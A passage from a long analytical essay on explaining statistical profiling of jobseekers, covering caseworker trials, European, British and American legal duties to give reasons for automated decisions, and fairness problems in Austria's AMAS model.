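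Suppose the clerk has a risk of 0.40 and the course would raise her chance of a job by 0.02. Another jobseeker has a risk of 0.30 and would gain 0.15. If only need counts (α = 1), the clerk should have the place. If need and gain count equally (α = 0.5), the clerk's value is 0.21 and the other jobseeker's is 0.225, so the other jobseeker should have it. The clerk's table has a detailed explanation of the 0.40 but no information about the 0.02.

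Ranking people by risk would still give the right order if those at higher risk always gained more. Rambjer notes that studies generally find larger gains among people at higher risk, but that they compare broad groups, such as people above and below the median. The pattern may not hold for people near the threshold, whose cases a caseworker is most likely to reconsider.

When municipalities were testing predictions of this kind, Danish researchers raised the more basic objection that finding a job is not the only relevant goal for people out of work (University of Copenhagen, *Researchers take a stand on algorithm design for job centers*). If the clerk were recovering from an illness, her caseworker might reasonably want to help with that before sending her on a course.

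#### The Swiss pilots

Two randomised trials in Switzerland tested whether statistical tools helped caseworkers, but neither tested explanations. The first, reported in 2007, took place in 21 offices and used a tool for choosing programmes. Räz reports that it had no statistically significant effect on employment and that few caseworkers accepted it. Rambjer describes what appears to be the same trial and attributes the result to caseworkers not following the recommendations. If so, the trial shows that caseworkers were not persuaded by the tool, but it does not show whether the tool's advice was good.

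In the second trial, the Fribourg pilot, caseworkers judged the tool negatively, found it hard to fit into their procedures and complained about the extra data entry. Yet jobseekers returned to work faster. It is unclear why a tool with modest accuracy and reluctant users had this effect. One guess is that it changed what caseworkers and clients talked about.

Caseworkers' opinion of a tool is therefore an unreliable guide to whether it helps jobseekers. An explanation could make a tool more popular without making it more effective, though it might have helped in the 21 offices, where caseworkers ignored the tool's advice.

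### Keeping professional judgement

Rules about overruling a tool affect how far caseworkers can use their own judgement. In Sweden in 2022, a caseworker needed a committee's approval to give someone job search assistance if the tool had recommended something else. The employment service also strongly advised caseworkers not to refuse this assistance when the tool recommended it, and required them to record a reason if they did. They were freer to depart from the tool's other recommendations.

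Under the committee rule, a caseworker who wanted to help had to argue for it. She saw neither the score nor what had produced it, so she could not show the committee where the tool had gone wrong. An explanation of the individual prediction would have given her specific reasons to dispute.

Rambjer's study bears on whether the caseworkers should have had more freedom to depart from the tool. Rambjer studied 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers in 2022. Jobseekers booked meetings online without knowing whom they would meet, so chance largely determined which caseworker they got. Rambjer could therefore compare caseworkers who followed the tool closely with those who often departed from it, and estimate what would have happened if every caseworker had followed it.

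Among jobseekers whom caseworkers left to search on their own, the share who found work was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been under the tool's recommendations, so caseworkers more often withheld help from people who needed it. Only one caseworker in five did better than the tool. Departures from the tool also lowered employment among jobseekers overall.

Poor predictions do not fully explain this. When caseworkers left people to search alone because they expected them to find a job soon, their choices were better than chance. Rambjer concludes that the caseworkers probably had other aims too. One may have been to respect jobseekers' preferences, which the service told caseworkers to consider. Excusing a reluctant client from a programme might have lowered the employment figures, but it would have given her a say, which procedural justice requires.

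The Swedish caseworkers received no explanations, so the study cannot show whether explanations would have improved their judgement. The experiment with job counsellors suggests they might not have. Findings from other public services are mixed. Rambjer cites a 2025 study by Grimon and Mills in which social services did better when staff and an algorithm worked together, and another in which judges, on average, predicted less accurately when they departed from an algorithm's recommendations.

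Override rates are weak evidence of how much officials use their judgement. The Catalan caseworkers who changed one assignment in five may have been correcting mistakes or introducing them. The Polish caseworkers who disengaged from profiling would have left most profiles unchanged, but so would caseworkers who had examined each profile and agreed with it. Räz thinks interpretable models could help prevent such disengagement. This is plausible, because an official who cannot see the reasons for a prediction has little to engage with. However, he did not test it, and a caseworker with too little time for each client may not read the explanation.

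Caseworkers have information that models lack. *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling* (Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn, 2024) compared ways of selecting jobseekers for counselling in Flanders and found that counsellors appeared to have valuable private information about them. Räz also cites German research suggesting that predictions improve when they combine administrative data with the assessments of caseworkers and jobseekers. An office could therefore ask for the caseworker's judgement before making the prediction, as well as letting her overrule it afterwards. With an interpretable model, the clerk could see how much the caseworker's judgement had affected the prediction.

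For *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues spent eight months in an American child-welfare agency that served about 900 families, where staff used four algorithms. They concluded that algorithms should support officials' discretion and not replace it, and that this works only if the agency's own procedures also support that discretion. They also wanted algorithms to pay more attention to people's strengths. The Estonian consultants similarly suspected that OTT concentrated too much on what counted against a client. A table of contributions to risk tends to do the same. In the clerk's table, only her command of the language counts in her favour, and a caseworker planning the clerk's next steps would also need to know what she is good at.

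Officials also need training to use explanations well. In *Trustworthy AI in the public sector*, de Fine Licht, Berman and Carlsson studied the Swedish service's tool and recommended that both managers and staff learn more about AI. At the end of the Estonian workshop, one consultant expected to use OTT more because she better understood how it supported her. Using it more is an improvement only if she also learns when to distrust it, which is easiest if she finds out what happened to the clients whose predictions she accepted or rejected.

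## What the law requires agencies to explain

Officials in many countries have a legal duty to give reasons for their decisions, such as an order that a jobseeker attend a course. Newer laws add specific duties for automated decisions. Most of these duties require less explanation than the clerk's table of contributions provides, and several do not apply if an official takes a real part in the decision.

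### Reasons and hearings

The duty to hear people before deciding against them long predates computers. In *Cooper v Wandsworth Board of Works* (1863), an English court ruled against a local board that had demolished a half-built house without first hearing the builder. The statute empowering the board did not mention a hearing, but the judges thought justice required one. Under the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights, EU institutions must now hear people before taking a measure against them, let them see their file and give them reasons. Swiss courts derive a duty to give reasons from the constitutional right to be heard. The reasons must be full enough for people to understand the decision and decide whether to appeal.

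These duties do not specify how much of the reasoning behind a decision an agency must explain. The clerk's office could cite only the regulation and her predicted risk. Statements of reasons often give just the legal rule and the fact that triggered it. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act of 1976 even lets authorities omit reasons when they issue a decision with automatic equipment and the circumstances do not require them. Its drafters presumably had in mind routine notices that apply a fixed rule to a few known facts.

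American law imposes similar duties. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) argues that they developed because judges and elected representatives could not follow the work of expert agencies. Courts therefore required agencies to keep records, give reasons and disclose information, which let judges review a decision without matching the agency's expertise. They often checked whether the decision was plausible rather than correct. This review is harder when a decision relies on a statistical prediction, because no official went through the reasoning that produced the prediction.

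### "Meaningful information" in the European Union

If the clerk lived in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, would entitle her to a copy of the data the office held about her. If the office had made an automated decision, she could also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The leading judgment on this right concerns a customer known as CK. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused her a contract for ten euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good, so the explanation seemed to contradict the decision.

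A court in Vienna appointed an expert to help determine what the company still had to tell her. The expert thought the company should give her her data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also thought she should get a list of the scores calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the information was accurate. These disclosures would have been at least as informative as the clerk's table. The Vienna court asked the EU's highest court whether the right went that far, and in particular whether it covered the influence of each input on the rating.

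The Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of an automated decision. The organisation must explain concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles it actually applied, however complicated its system is. A complex formula is not enough, nor is a description of every step of the calculation, because most people would not understand either.

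The judges suggested that the Vienna court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which states how far a change in CK's data would have led to a different result. They did not require the organisation to disclose the influence of each input. It is slightly unclear how much else people must learn about the use of their data. The English text of the judgment requires that they can understand which of their data the organisation used, and the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used".

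The clerk's office could therefore probably comply by giving a single counterfactual explanation, even one that mentioned her age and not the missing job. Her right to a copy of her data partly makes up for this. The judges treated it as a separate right that lets people check whether their data are correct, so she could still find out from her file that the job was missing.

The judgment supports the protection version of Räz's argument. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the main purpose of the information is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons. The court did not rely on the idea that officials owe people an explanation out of respect, even if those people never use it. In practice the two arguments may lead to much the same result. People do not have to justify a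 request for their data, so someone who only wants to understand a decision has the same right as someone preparing an appeal.

### Decisions in which an official takes part

The right to an explanation has a large gap for public agencies, because it is certain to apply only to automated decisions covered by Article 22 of the GDPR. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) identifies three conditions for Article 22 to apply: there must be a decision, based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects. An order to attend a course has legal effects, but the clerk's caseworker signed it, so it may not have been based solely on automated processing.

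A decision can fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if an official signs it. European data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be more than a token review. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice went further and held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. By the same logic, a risk prediction that caseworkers almost always follow could be an automated decision even though an official signs every letter.

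The Austrian employment service defended its profiling tool by arguing that caseworkers made the decisions. In December 2023, shortly after the SCHUFA judgment, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court sent the case back to a lower court because it had not properly examined how far the caseworkers' decisions depended on the tool. A jobseeker's right to an explanation may therefore depend on how often caseworkers depart from the tool's predictions, which she has no way of knowing.

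Article 22 guarantees human intervention, a chance to express one's view and a way to contest the decision only if the decision rests on a contract or on consent. An employment office would usually rely on the remaining exception, a national law that authorises automated decisions. Such a law must contain suitable safeguards, but the GDPR lets each country choose them.

#### France

French law comes closest to requiring a table of contributions. Under a 2016 act and a 2017 decree, a public authority that bases a decision about an individual on an algorithm must tell the person so. On request, it must then disclose in an intelligible form:

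- how, and how far, the algorithm contributed to the decision
- which data it processed and where they came from
- its parameters and, where applicable, their weights, as applied to the person's situation
- the operations it carried out

The duty also covers decisions in which an official takes part. The clerk would be entitled to learn that the office's model added 0.3 because she had no recent job, since a logistic regression has weights and the office would have to show how they apply to her. A random forest does not have one weight for each attribute, so the words "where applicable" may allow an office that uses this kind of model to disclose less.

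France is stricter about decisions that officials don't review. In 2018 its Constitutional Council ruled that an authority may base a decision solely on an algorithm only if it can explain to the person affected, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm worked in their case. The Council therefore ruled out basing decisions solely on algorithms that can revise their own rules without the authority's control. This wouldn't exclude a random forest that stayed fixed after training, but the authority would still have to explain it in detail.

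The duty does not cover secrets that the law protects. Parliament also made an exception for universities that use algorithms to help rank applicants. They must disclose the criteria and reasons for a decision only on request, and can keep their selection committees' discussions confidential.

#### The AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation even when a decision is not solely automated. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people may ask for an explanation of a decision that an organisation took on the basis of output from a high-risk AI system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III of the act lists high-risk systems, including tools that authorities use to decide who may receive essential public benefits and services. A profiling tool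 that controls access to support for jobseekers would probably count as high-risk.

The explanation has to cover the role of the AI system in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. An office could arguably satisfy this by telling the clerk that a model had predicted her risk, that the caseworker had relied on the prediction, and that people above the threshold have to attend. The article does not require the office to explain how much each attribute contributed to the prediction. National law may make exceptions, and the article applies only where no other EU law gives the same right. A commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the article may have limited practical effect because it is overshadowed by the GDPR.

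An interpretable model may not count as an AI system. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that some uses of linear and logistic regression fall outside the definition. The clerk's office might therefore have no duty under Article 86 because its model was simple, while an office using a random forest would have one.

It is also unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act in July 2026 and postponed the rules on high-risk systems in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It left the general start date of 2 August 2026 unchanged. Article 86 was not postponed, so on a literal reading it already applies. But it concerns high-risk systems, and the provisions that define these do not apply until December 2027. An agency could reasonably argue that it has no high-risk systems until then.

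Older systems may have even longer to comply. The amended act generally applies to high-risk systems in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the same date. An employment office that introduced its model in 2026 and did not significantly change its design might therefore not have to explain predictions under the act for almost four years.

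Borrowers now have a clearer right to an explanation than jobseekers do. Under the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, consumers can ask for an explanation of a credit assessment that involves automated processing of their data, and for a review by a person, even if the assessment is only partly automated.

#### Britain

Britain replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. The new rules permit most significant automated decisions, but Article 22C requires that people receive information about the decision and be able to comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

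Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, points out that these safeguards do not apply to decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI strongly influenced the outcome. The clerk would lose the protection of Article 22C if her caseworker seriously considered her case. This has some logic, because a caseworker who does so can hear her objections. But the caseworker may still rely heavily on a prediction that neither of them understands.

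Huq thinks an older rule, that officials must take reasonable steps to inform themselves before deciding, could fill part of the gap. The rule comes from a 1976 ruling by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. The education secretary had ordered Tameside council to proceed with a plan to abolish its grammar schools. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time if it kept the schools, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The court held that the order was unlawful because he had not found out whether the council could manage without those teachers.

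According to Huq, an official who relies substantially on an AI recommendation should inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. The Swedish caseworkers who saw only a recommended category would have found this difficult. Courts apply the duty leniently, intervening only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig has questioned whether this test is strict enough for decisions that rely on AI. Huq replies that it already requires more inquiry when an authority relies more heavily on a system. The duty concerns what officials know, so a caseworker could fulfil it without explaining anything to the clerk.

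### Due process in the United States

The United States has no general right to an explanation of an automated decision by a public agency. People have relied on the constitutional guarantee of due process, which requires fair procedures before the state takes away someone's liberty or property, which can include benefits and public jobs. Since *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts have generally weighed the person's interest, the risk of a mistake and the value of additional safeguards against the burden on the government. This test resembles Posner's cost-based view of procedures.

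*K.W. v. Armstrong* concerned Idaho adults with developmental disabilities who received care at home. The state began to set their budgets with a formula, and many budgets fell. The letters announcing the cuts did not properly explain them. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an order that blocked the cuts, partly because people could not effectively challenge a cut without knowing the reason for it. After obtaining the formula, the plaintiffs' experts found that its developers had discarded most of the original records because the data were incomplete or implausible. In 2016 a judge held that the formula produced arbitrary results and violated due process.

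Even an exact list of how much each factor contributed to one person's budget would not have shown that the weights came from a small and unrepresentative set of records. To find this flaw, the plaintiffs needed the formula, the data behind it and experts to examine both.

Teachers in Houston, Texas, challenged a scoring system that estimated how much each of them had improved their pupils' test results. The school district used the scores to dismiss teachers. A private company calculated the scores and kept its method secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could check them. Even a known error was hard to correct, because the company would have had to repeat the analysis for the whole district, which could have changed other teachers' scores.

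In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the judge let the teachers' due-process claim proceed because they had no meaningful way to ensure that their scores were correct. The district then settled and agreed not to fire teachers based on scores they could not independently test. The case never produced a final ruling, but it suggests a stricter standard than the European one, because the teachers needed to be able to recalculate their scores and a counterfactual explanation would not have let them do so. The clerk could recalculate her score from the table, as long as the office also published the model's weights so that she could see it had used the same ones for everyone.

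### Trade secrets

Agencies often buy their models, and vendors may claim that disclosure would reveal a trade secret. The Houston judge did not order the company to disclose its method. He reasoned that if a public agency bases important decisions on a secret algorithm in a way that violates due process, the right remedy is to end the policy and let the algorithm stay secret. The district therefore could not use the company's method to dismiss people.

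Wisconsin's Supreme Court had accepted more secrecy in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis objected that the judge who sentenced him had consulted COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool whose developer treated the weights of its factors as a trade secret. The court allowed this because Loomis could check the answers and public records used to calculate his score, and because the score was not the deciding factor. He could correct errors in that information but could not challenge the weight given to each factor. The court also required reports containing COMPAS scores to include written warnings about the tool's limitations.

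Under European law, a supervisory authority or court, rather than the vendor, decides how much of a claimed trade secret a person may see. The organisation claiming secrecy must show the information to that authority or court. The Austrian data protection law in CK's case generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a country could not impose such a rule, because the competing interests must be weighed in each case.

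This arrangement is sensible, but it is slow for someone with a course starting next month. CK won a final ruling in October 2019 and was still trying to enforce it when the EU judgment came more than five years later. An agency could avoid this delay by buying software only under contracts that let the agency disclose how a person's attributes produced a prediction.

### Secrecy against cheats

Agencies also keep models secret because people who know how a model works might manipulate it. The Dutch government used this argument to defend SyRI, a system that combined data from several public bodies to find people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. The authorities could investigate anyone the system flagged as a risk. The law did not require the authorities to tell people that SyRI had processed their data, and the government refused to publish the risk model or its indicators.

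In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI because it violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but objected that the legislation was not transparent enough for anyone to check how the system worked, including whether it discriminated. Discrimination was a serious concern because authorities had used SyRI mainly in poorer neighbourhoods. The judges had not seen the model either, so they could not verify the government's claim that the system was fairly simple.

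The judgment requires that the public, or someone acting for it, be able to check that the interference with private life is justified, but it does not require agencies to publish every detail of a fraud model. An agency could meet part of this requirement by disclosing the model to an independent auditor. However, an auditor who does not know an individual's circumstances cannot tell her that her file is wrong.

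The argument about cheating is also weaker against giving individual explanations than against publishing the full model. An explanation after the decision shows only how the model treated one file, although people could pool many explanations to reconstruct the rest of the model. Secrecy might be reasonable for a few fraud indicators, such as signs of undeclared savings, but it would be hard to justify for a model like Räz's, which relies on the office's own records.

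### Lawful explanations that inform nobody

Critics argued in 2026 that organisations can comply with these laws without helping anyone understand a decision. *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026) summarises several of their papers. Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber reviewed research meant to connect the law with technical methods of explanation and found that most of it does not. Łukasz Górski, a legal scholar in Poland, calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". The article also cites proofs by Freiesleben and colleagues that common explanation methods are poor evidence that a decision was wrong.

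The criticism also applies to the counterfactual explanations that the Court of Justice of the European Union suggested, because an office can choose the least useful one. The judges tied the right to an explanation to people's ability to contest decisions, so a national court could reject such an explanation. But the court would first have to notice the problem, and few people would go to court over a letter that seemed clear.

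A stricter law could require agencies to disclose how much every attribute contributed to a decision, as French law roughly does. This would prevent an agency from citing only the most convenient fact, but with a large model the list would not be concise or intelligible. An agency could meet both needs by sending a short explanation with each decision and providing the full list on request.

### Checking explanations against the statute

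An explanation can also be faithful to a computer system and still fail to justify a decision under the law. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, propose checking for this automatically. They tested their method on CalFresh, California's version of the federal food assistance programme. Counties must send applicants a notice with the legal basis for each decision. The check works as follows:

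1. A large language model converts the eligibility rules into formal conditions, each linked to the provision it comes from.
2. Software converts the explanation in the notice and the facts of the case into statements that use the same terms.
3. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of conditions can all be true together, compares the statements with the rules.
4. If they conflict, the solver identifies which conditions clash, and the software traces them to the provisions.

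Suppose a notice refuses a household because its income is too high, but the income stated in the notice is below the legal limit. The solver reports that the notice conflicts with the provision on income, which the household or its adviser could then cite in an appeal.

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla used 50 decisions from California's public register of appeals, covering income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. The check found legal violations in explanations that seemed reasonable or complete to human readers. All the cases were disputed, so they do not show how common such violations are. The original case files were not available, so the researchers reconstructed the notices from the appeal decisions. A conflict between an explanation and the law shows only that the explanation does not justify the decision, which might still be correct for another reason. The language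 model could also misread a rule, and the check would then compare the notice with the wrong law.

Their method suits food assistance because the law sets out the conditions. In the clerk's case, a solver could detect that a letter ordering her to attend with a risk of 33 per cent broke the regulation, which requires more than 35. It could not check whether being over 55 should add 0.6 to her score, because no statute contains that figure. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla want public agencies to shift from making algorithms interpretable to making their explanations auditable. An office that uses predictions would need to do both, because the regulation sets the threshold but the model determines who is above it.

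Caputo proposes a way for American courts to examine the model as well. Agencies would keep a file on each AI system that records its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions, and judges would defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly. Some updates to a model would count as changes to the rule it applies, so the agency would have to follow a formal procedure before making them. An employment office that refitted its model every year might have to justify increasing the weight of age from 0.6 to 0.9. Older jobseekers could not discover such a change from their own letters, since each would show only the current weight.

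## Injustice that an explanation does not remove

A published model can still treat people unjustly, as the surname rule did. Real cases are often harder to judge. Austria's employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), developed a model that lowered people's scores for being women, being over 50, having care duties or having a health impairment. The AMS published these terms and argued that they were accurate and mostly worked in women's favour.

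### The Austrian formula

Synthesis Forschung, a private research company, built the model, which was called AMAS, from the German for "labour market chances assistance system". According to *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), the service piloted AMAS in autumn 2018 but never used it as a live system.

*Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018) gives a formula for the chance that a newly registered person will have at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months. It is a logistic regression like the one in the clerk's office, but here a negative contribution means a lower chance of finding work. The starting score of 0.10 is for Austrian men under 30 who had no more than compulsory schooling, worked in services, lived in a district with a good labour market, had a job for at least three-quarters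 of the past four years and had not registered as unemployed in that time. The table's example is a woman of 56 with care duties and a health impairment who otherwise matches this group.

| Attribute | Contribution | Score so far | Chance so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score | +0.10 | 0.10 | 52% |
| Woman | −0.14 | −0.04 | 49% |
| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 | −0.74 | 32% |
| Care duties | −0.15 | −0.89 | 29% |
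| Health impairment | −0.67 | −1.56 | 17% |

A man of 56 with the same care duties and the same impairment would have a 22 per cent chance, because the formula counts care duties only for women.

Some of the other terms are surprising. For example, people who had registered as unemployed in at least three of the past four years gained 1.98 points, perhaps because many of them do seasonal work and soon return to it.

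AMAS sorted people into three groups:

- high chances: more than a 66 per cent chance of 90 days' work within seven months
- low chances: less than a 25 per cent chance of 180 days' work within two years
- middle chances: everyone else

The service planned to give most support to the middle group. The woman of 56 scores far below 66 per cent, so she would be in the middle or the low group. She could not tell which from the published formula, because the low group depended on a separate two-year estimate whose weights Holl and colleagues did not print. Kayser-Bril (2019) reported in *Austria's employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem* that the service had released only two of its 96 models. Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025) add in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* that the published formula was a simplified version of the procedure AMS used. AMAS was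 therefore only partly open, but the terms that people objected to were in the published part.

### The agency's defence

The fullest defence of the model is AMS's *Beurteilung Arbeitsuchender mithilfe eines Algorithmus* (2019), a letter from its chairman, Herbert Buchinger, to Austria's ombud for equal treatment. Buchinger argued that the negative terms only reflected what the service had observed, which was that women and older people found work less often and that care duties affected unemployed women's chances but not men's. The service also found that, after a long period out of work, women were more likely than comparable men to find a job, so being a woman raised their scores in some of its models.

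The ombud had asked why young Austrian men were the starting group. Buchinger correctly replied that the choice made no difference to anyone's result.

He also argued that a lower score often brought more help. The figures in Holl and colleagues' document support this for women. Among people with complete records at the start of their unemployment, 39 per cent of men and 21 per cent of women were in the high group, which was to receive the least support. Three per cent of men and five per cent of women were in the low group, and the remaining 58 per cent of men and 74 per cent of women were in the middle group.

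The term for women could decide a person's group. Suppose a man in the starting group had registered as unemployed once before, briefly. The formula adds 0.65 for this, so his chance is 68 per cent and he is in the high group. A woman with the same record has a chance of 65 per cent and is in the middle group. If AMS had deleted the term for women, as critics might have wished, she would have lost support.

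The defence is much weaker for older people. Buchinger acknowledged that they were over-represented in the low group and under-represented in the other two. People also tended to move into the low group the longer they were out of work. Among those with complete records, 45 per cent were in it after 12 months and 65 per cent after 24 months.

Sources disagree about what the low group stood to lose. According to Buchinger, its members could choose outside providers who offered at least twice as much counselling as AMS's own offices. AMS told its counsellors in a script that this arrangement was also meant to free their time for the middle group and for finding people jobs. Achterhold and colleagues write that the low group received no support measures from AMS itself. Buchinger conceded that low chances might exclude people from some funded programmes, and AMS wanted to make intensive training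 for skilled trades depend on a favourable forecast. A 56-year-old woman who hoped to retrain would have had reason to object, even if she received twice as much counselling.

In 2019 jobseekers could ask AMS which group they were in, and the service also planned to have caseworkers tell them the main factors behind the result. The 56-year-old woman might have received a faithful explanation that included her sex and age. By Räz's argument, this would have treated her more justly than giving her no explanation, but it would not have settled whether AMS should use those attributes or keep her off a training course because of them.

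### Choosing the outcome and the consequence

Before a model can calculate how much each factor contributed to a prediction, somebody has to choose what it predicts. AMAS counted a person as successful after three months of work in seven. Achterhold and colleagues found that young women looking for work in Vienna had got jobs more often than young men, but they point out that the women may have taken more short-term jobs. If so, a model with this target would count a series of temporary contracts as success and move those women into the group with the least support. A model that predicted whether people were still in work after two years might have sorted them differently. Neither model's list of contributions would show that a different target could have been chosen.

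The outcome the model predicts also includes the effect of past help, because the people in the records had received support from caseworkers. Suppose women returning from parental leave had often found work because the service sent them on a good course. The model would give similar women a high chance of finding work, and an office that relied on it might stop offering them the course. Each woman's explanation would describe the model accurately, although her chance without the course could be much lower.

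Buchinger wrote that AMS had set its thresholds at 66 and 25 per cent to reach hit rates of about 80 and 85 per cent. The hit rate is the share of people in the high or low group for whom the prediction came true. Predictions were less accurate towards the middle of the scale, so a person could be in the middle group because her prediction was uncertain, whether or not help would do her much good. Buchinger saw this as caution, since doubtful cases went to the group with the most support. That is reasonable, but it is a policy choice, as is the Swedish practice of moving thresholds to suit the budget. Kayser-Bril describes an analysis by Paola Lopez, a mathematician at the University of Vienna, who objected that the thresholds came from technical considerations unrelated to employment policy and could have been very different.

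The same score can lead to more help in one country and less in another. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Kern, Bach and colleagues 2021), a German study with the same main title as the Austrian audit, uses AMAS as an example. It suggests that women would be more likely than men to receive extensive support if an office gave priority to people with low chances, and less likely if it gave priority to the middle group. The Austrian figures for new jobseekers suggest the opposite for the second policy, because so many more men were in the high group. Readers can infer little from a weight of −0.14 alone, because its effect on women depends on how many people are near each threshold and on what the office does for each group.

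Kern and colleagues used German records to test policies that selected the top 10 per cent of jobseekers by risk, the top 25 per cent or the middle 50 per cent. They compared the effects on women, on people without German citizenship and on combinations of the two, and found that the choice of policy greatly affected how fair the results were for these groups. The choice of model matters too, since equally accurate models can classify different people as high risk. Bach and colleagues note that the public rarely learns which alternatives an agency tried and rejected.

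### Judging people by other people's records

A prediction of 17 per cent describes a group of people. Holl and colleagues assigned the same chance to everybody with the same combination of attributes, and about 29,000 combinations occurred in practice. AMAS took no account of motivation, debts, addiction or housing. The woman of 56 would have had the same score even if she was unusually determined or her impairment made no difference to office work. Many people would object that this fails to treat her as an individual. Her predicted chance was low because other women, other people over 50 and other people with impairments found work less often, perhaps partly because employers turned them away.

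Human officials generalise too. A caseworker who thinks that people of 56 rarely find office jobs is also judging the woman by other people, and may do so less consistently than a formula. The Federal Administrative Court, which heard the first appeal about AMAS, reasoned that whoever assesses someone's job prospects weights factors, whether or not the assessment is automated. Kern and colleagues cite more than 60 years of psychological research in which statistical models and simple rules predicted outcomes such as academic success more accurately than people did.

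This is a good answer to the demand that officials avoid generalisations altogether, since nobody can predict anything without experience of other cases. But it does not answer the more modest demand that officials use the relevant information about each person and let her show that she is an exception. Miller's idea of a fair procedure, which tries to uncover all the relevant information, supports this second demand.

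On paper, AMAS met this requirement. According to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, caseworkers were supposed to discuss the estimate with each jobseeker and record any disagreement, and they could replace the estimate with their own. But a person's judgement can be less generous than a model's. When AMS compared early versions of its predictions with caseworkers' assessments, the two agreed in three cases out of four, and caseworkers tended to be slightly more pessimistic in the rest. AMS therefore planned an additional check, with tests and interviews, before a caseworker could move anyone down into the low group.

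An explanation helps with some attributes more than others. If the woman learns that her impairment lowered her score, she can reply that it does not affect the work she does. She has no similar reply to a deduction for being a woman, because her sex is correctly recorded and no evidence about her own career would remove the deduction. Achterhold and colleagues similarly point out that the attributes in AMAS gave jobseekers few ways to improve their scores.

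Whether the deduction wrongs her depends largely on its consequences. If employers discriminate against women, the office can make up for part of the damage by giving her more help, or add to it by withholding training because employers are unlikely to hire her. Her explanation would show the same number in both cases.

Deleting sensitive attributes would not solve the problem. The Flemish employment service leaves ethnic origin out of its model, yet the model is more likely to give false alarms about jobseekers from minorities, partly because it uses language skills. Explanations of such a model also reveal less about what it does.

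### Unequal errors

A jobseeker cannot learn from an explanation of her own case how often the model is wrong about people like her. To find out, someone has to compare many predictions with actual outcomes for each group.

Whether the model treated men and women equally also depends on how one counts errors. Holl and colleagues reported that 80 per cent of both the men and the women in the high group found work as predicted. But the high group contained 39 per cent of men and 21 per cent of women, so the model wrongly expected about 78 of every 1,000 men to find work, against about 42 of every 1,000 women. By this measure, men were more likely to miss out on support because of a mistake. When the ombud asked how errors split between false positives and false negatives, Buchinger answered that the distinction made no sense for AMAS. Only one kind of error was possible in the high group and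 only the other in the low group, and the service made no prediction about the middle group that could turn out wrong.

#### The audit

Achterhold and colleagues carried out the first audit of AMAS on data about real people. They used records of 678 jobseekers under 25 who had registered in Vienna in 2014 and taken part in a survey. AMS had a separate model for young people, which they rebuilt from published coefficients. It could place jobseekers only in the high or the middle group. They held out 30 per cent of the jobseekers for testing.

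The model classified 67 per cent of people correctly. Only half of those it placed in the high group found work, so the other half would have lost support they needed. The model's term for women was positive, at +0.20. Women found work more often than men by 9 percentage points, but the model placed them in the high group more often by 19 points. Among people who did not find work, women were also more likely than men to be wrongly placed in the high group, again by 19 points. Critics had complained that the main formula lowered women's scores, but in this model the injustice came from a term that raised them.

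These figures are less certain than they look. The audit's percentages imply that the model placed only about 20 of the roughly 200 test subjects in the high group, nearly all of them women, and that about ten of these did not find work. The gap in errors is therefore based on about ten people. The survey also predated AMAS by several years, and its questions about health and children were substitutes for the records that AMS would have used. The audit is good evidence that a service should test each of its models separately, but weaker evidence of how biased this one is.

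#### Correcting the errors

Achterhold and colleagues then tried several ways of making the model fairer. One of them, using different thresholds for women and men, cut the gap in mistaken high placements from 19 points to 4. But the share of people without work whom the model wrongly placed in the high group rose from 7 to 11 per cent, and only 38 per cent of those in the high group now found work.

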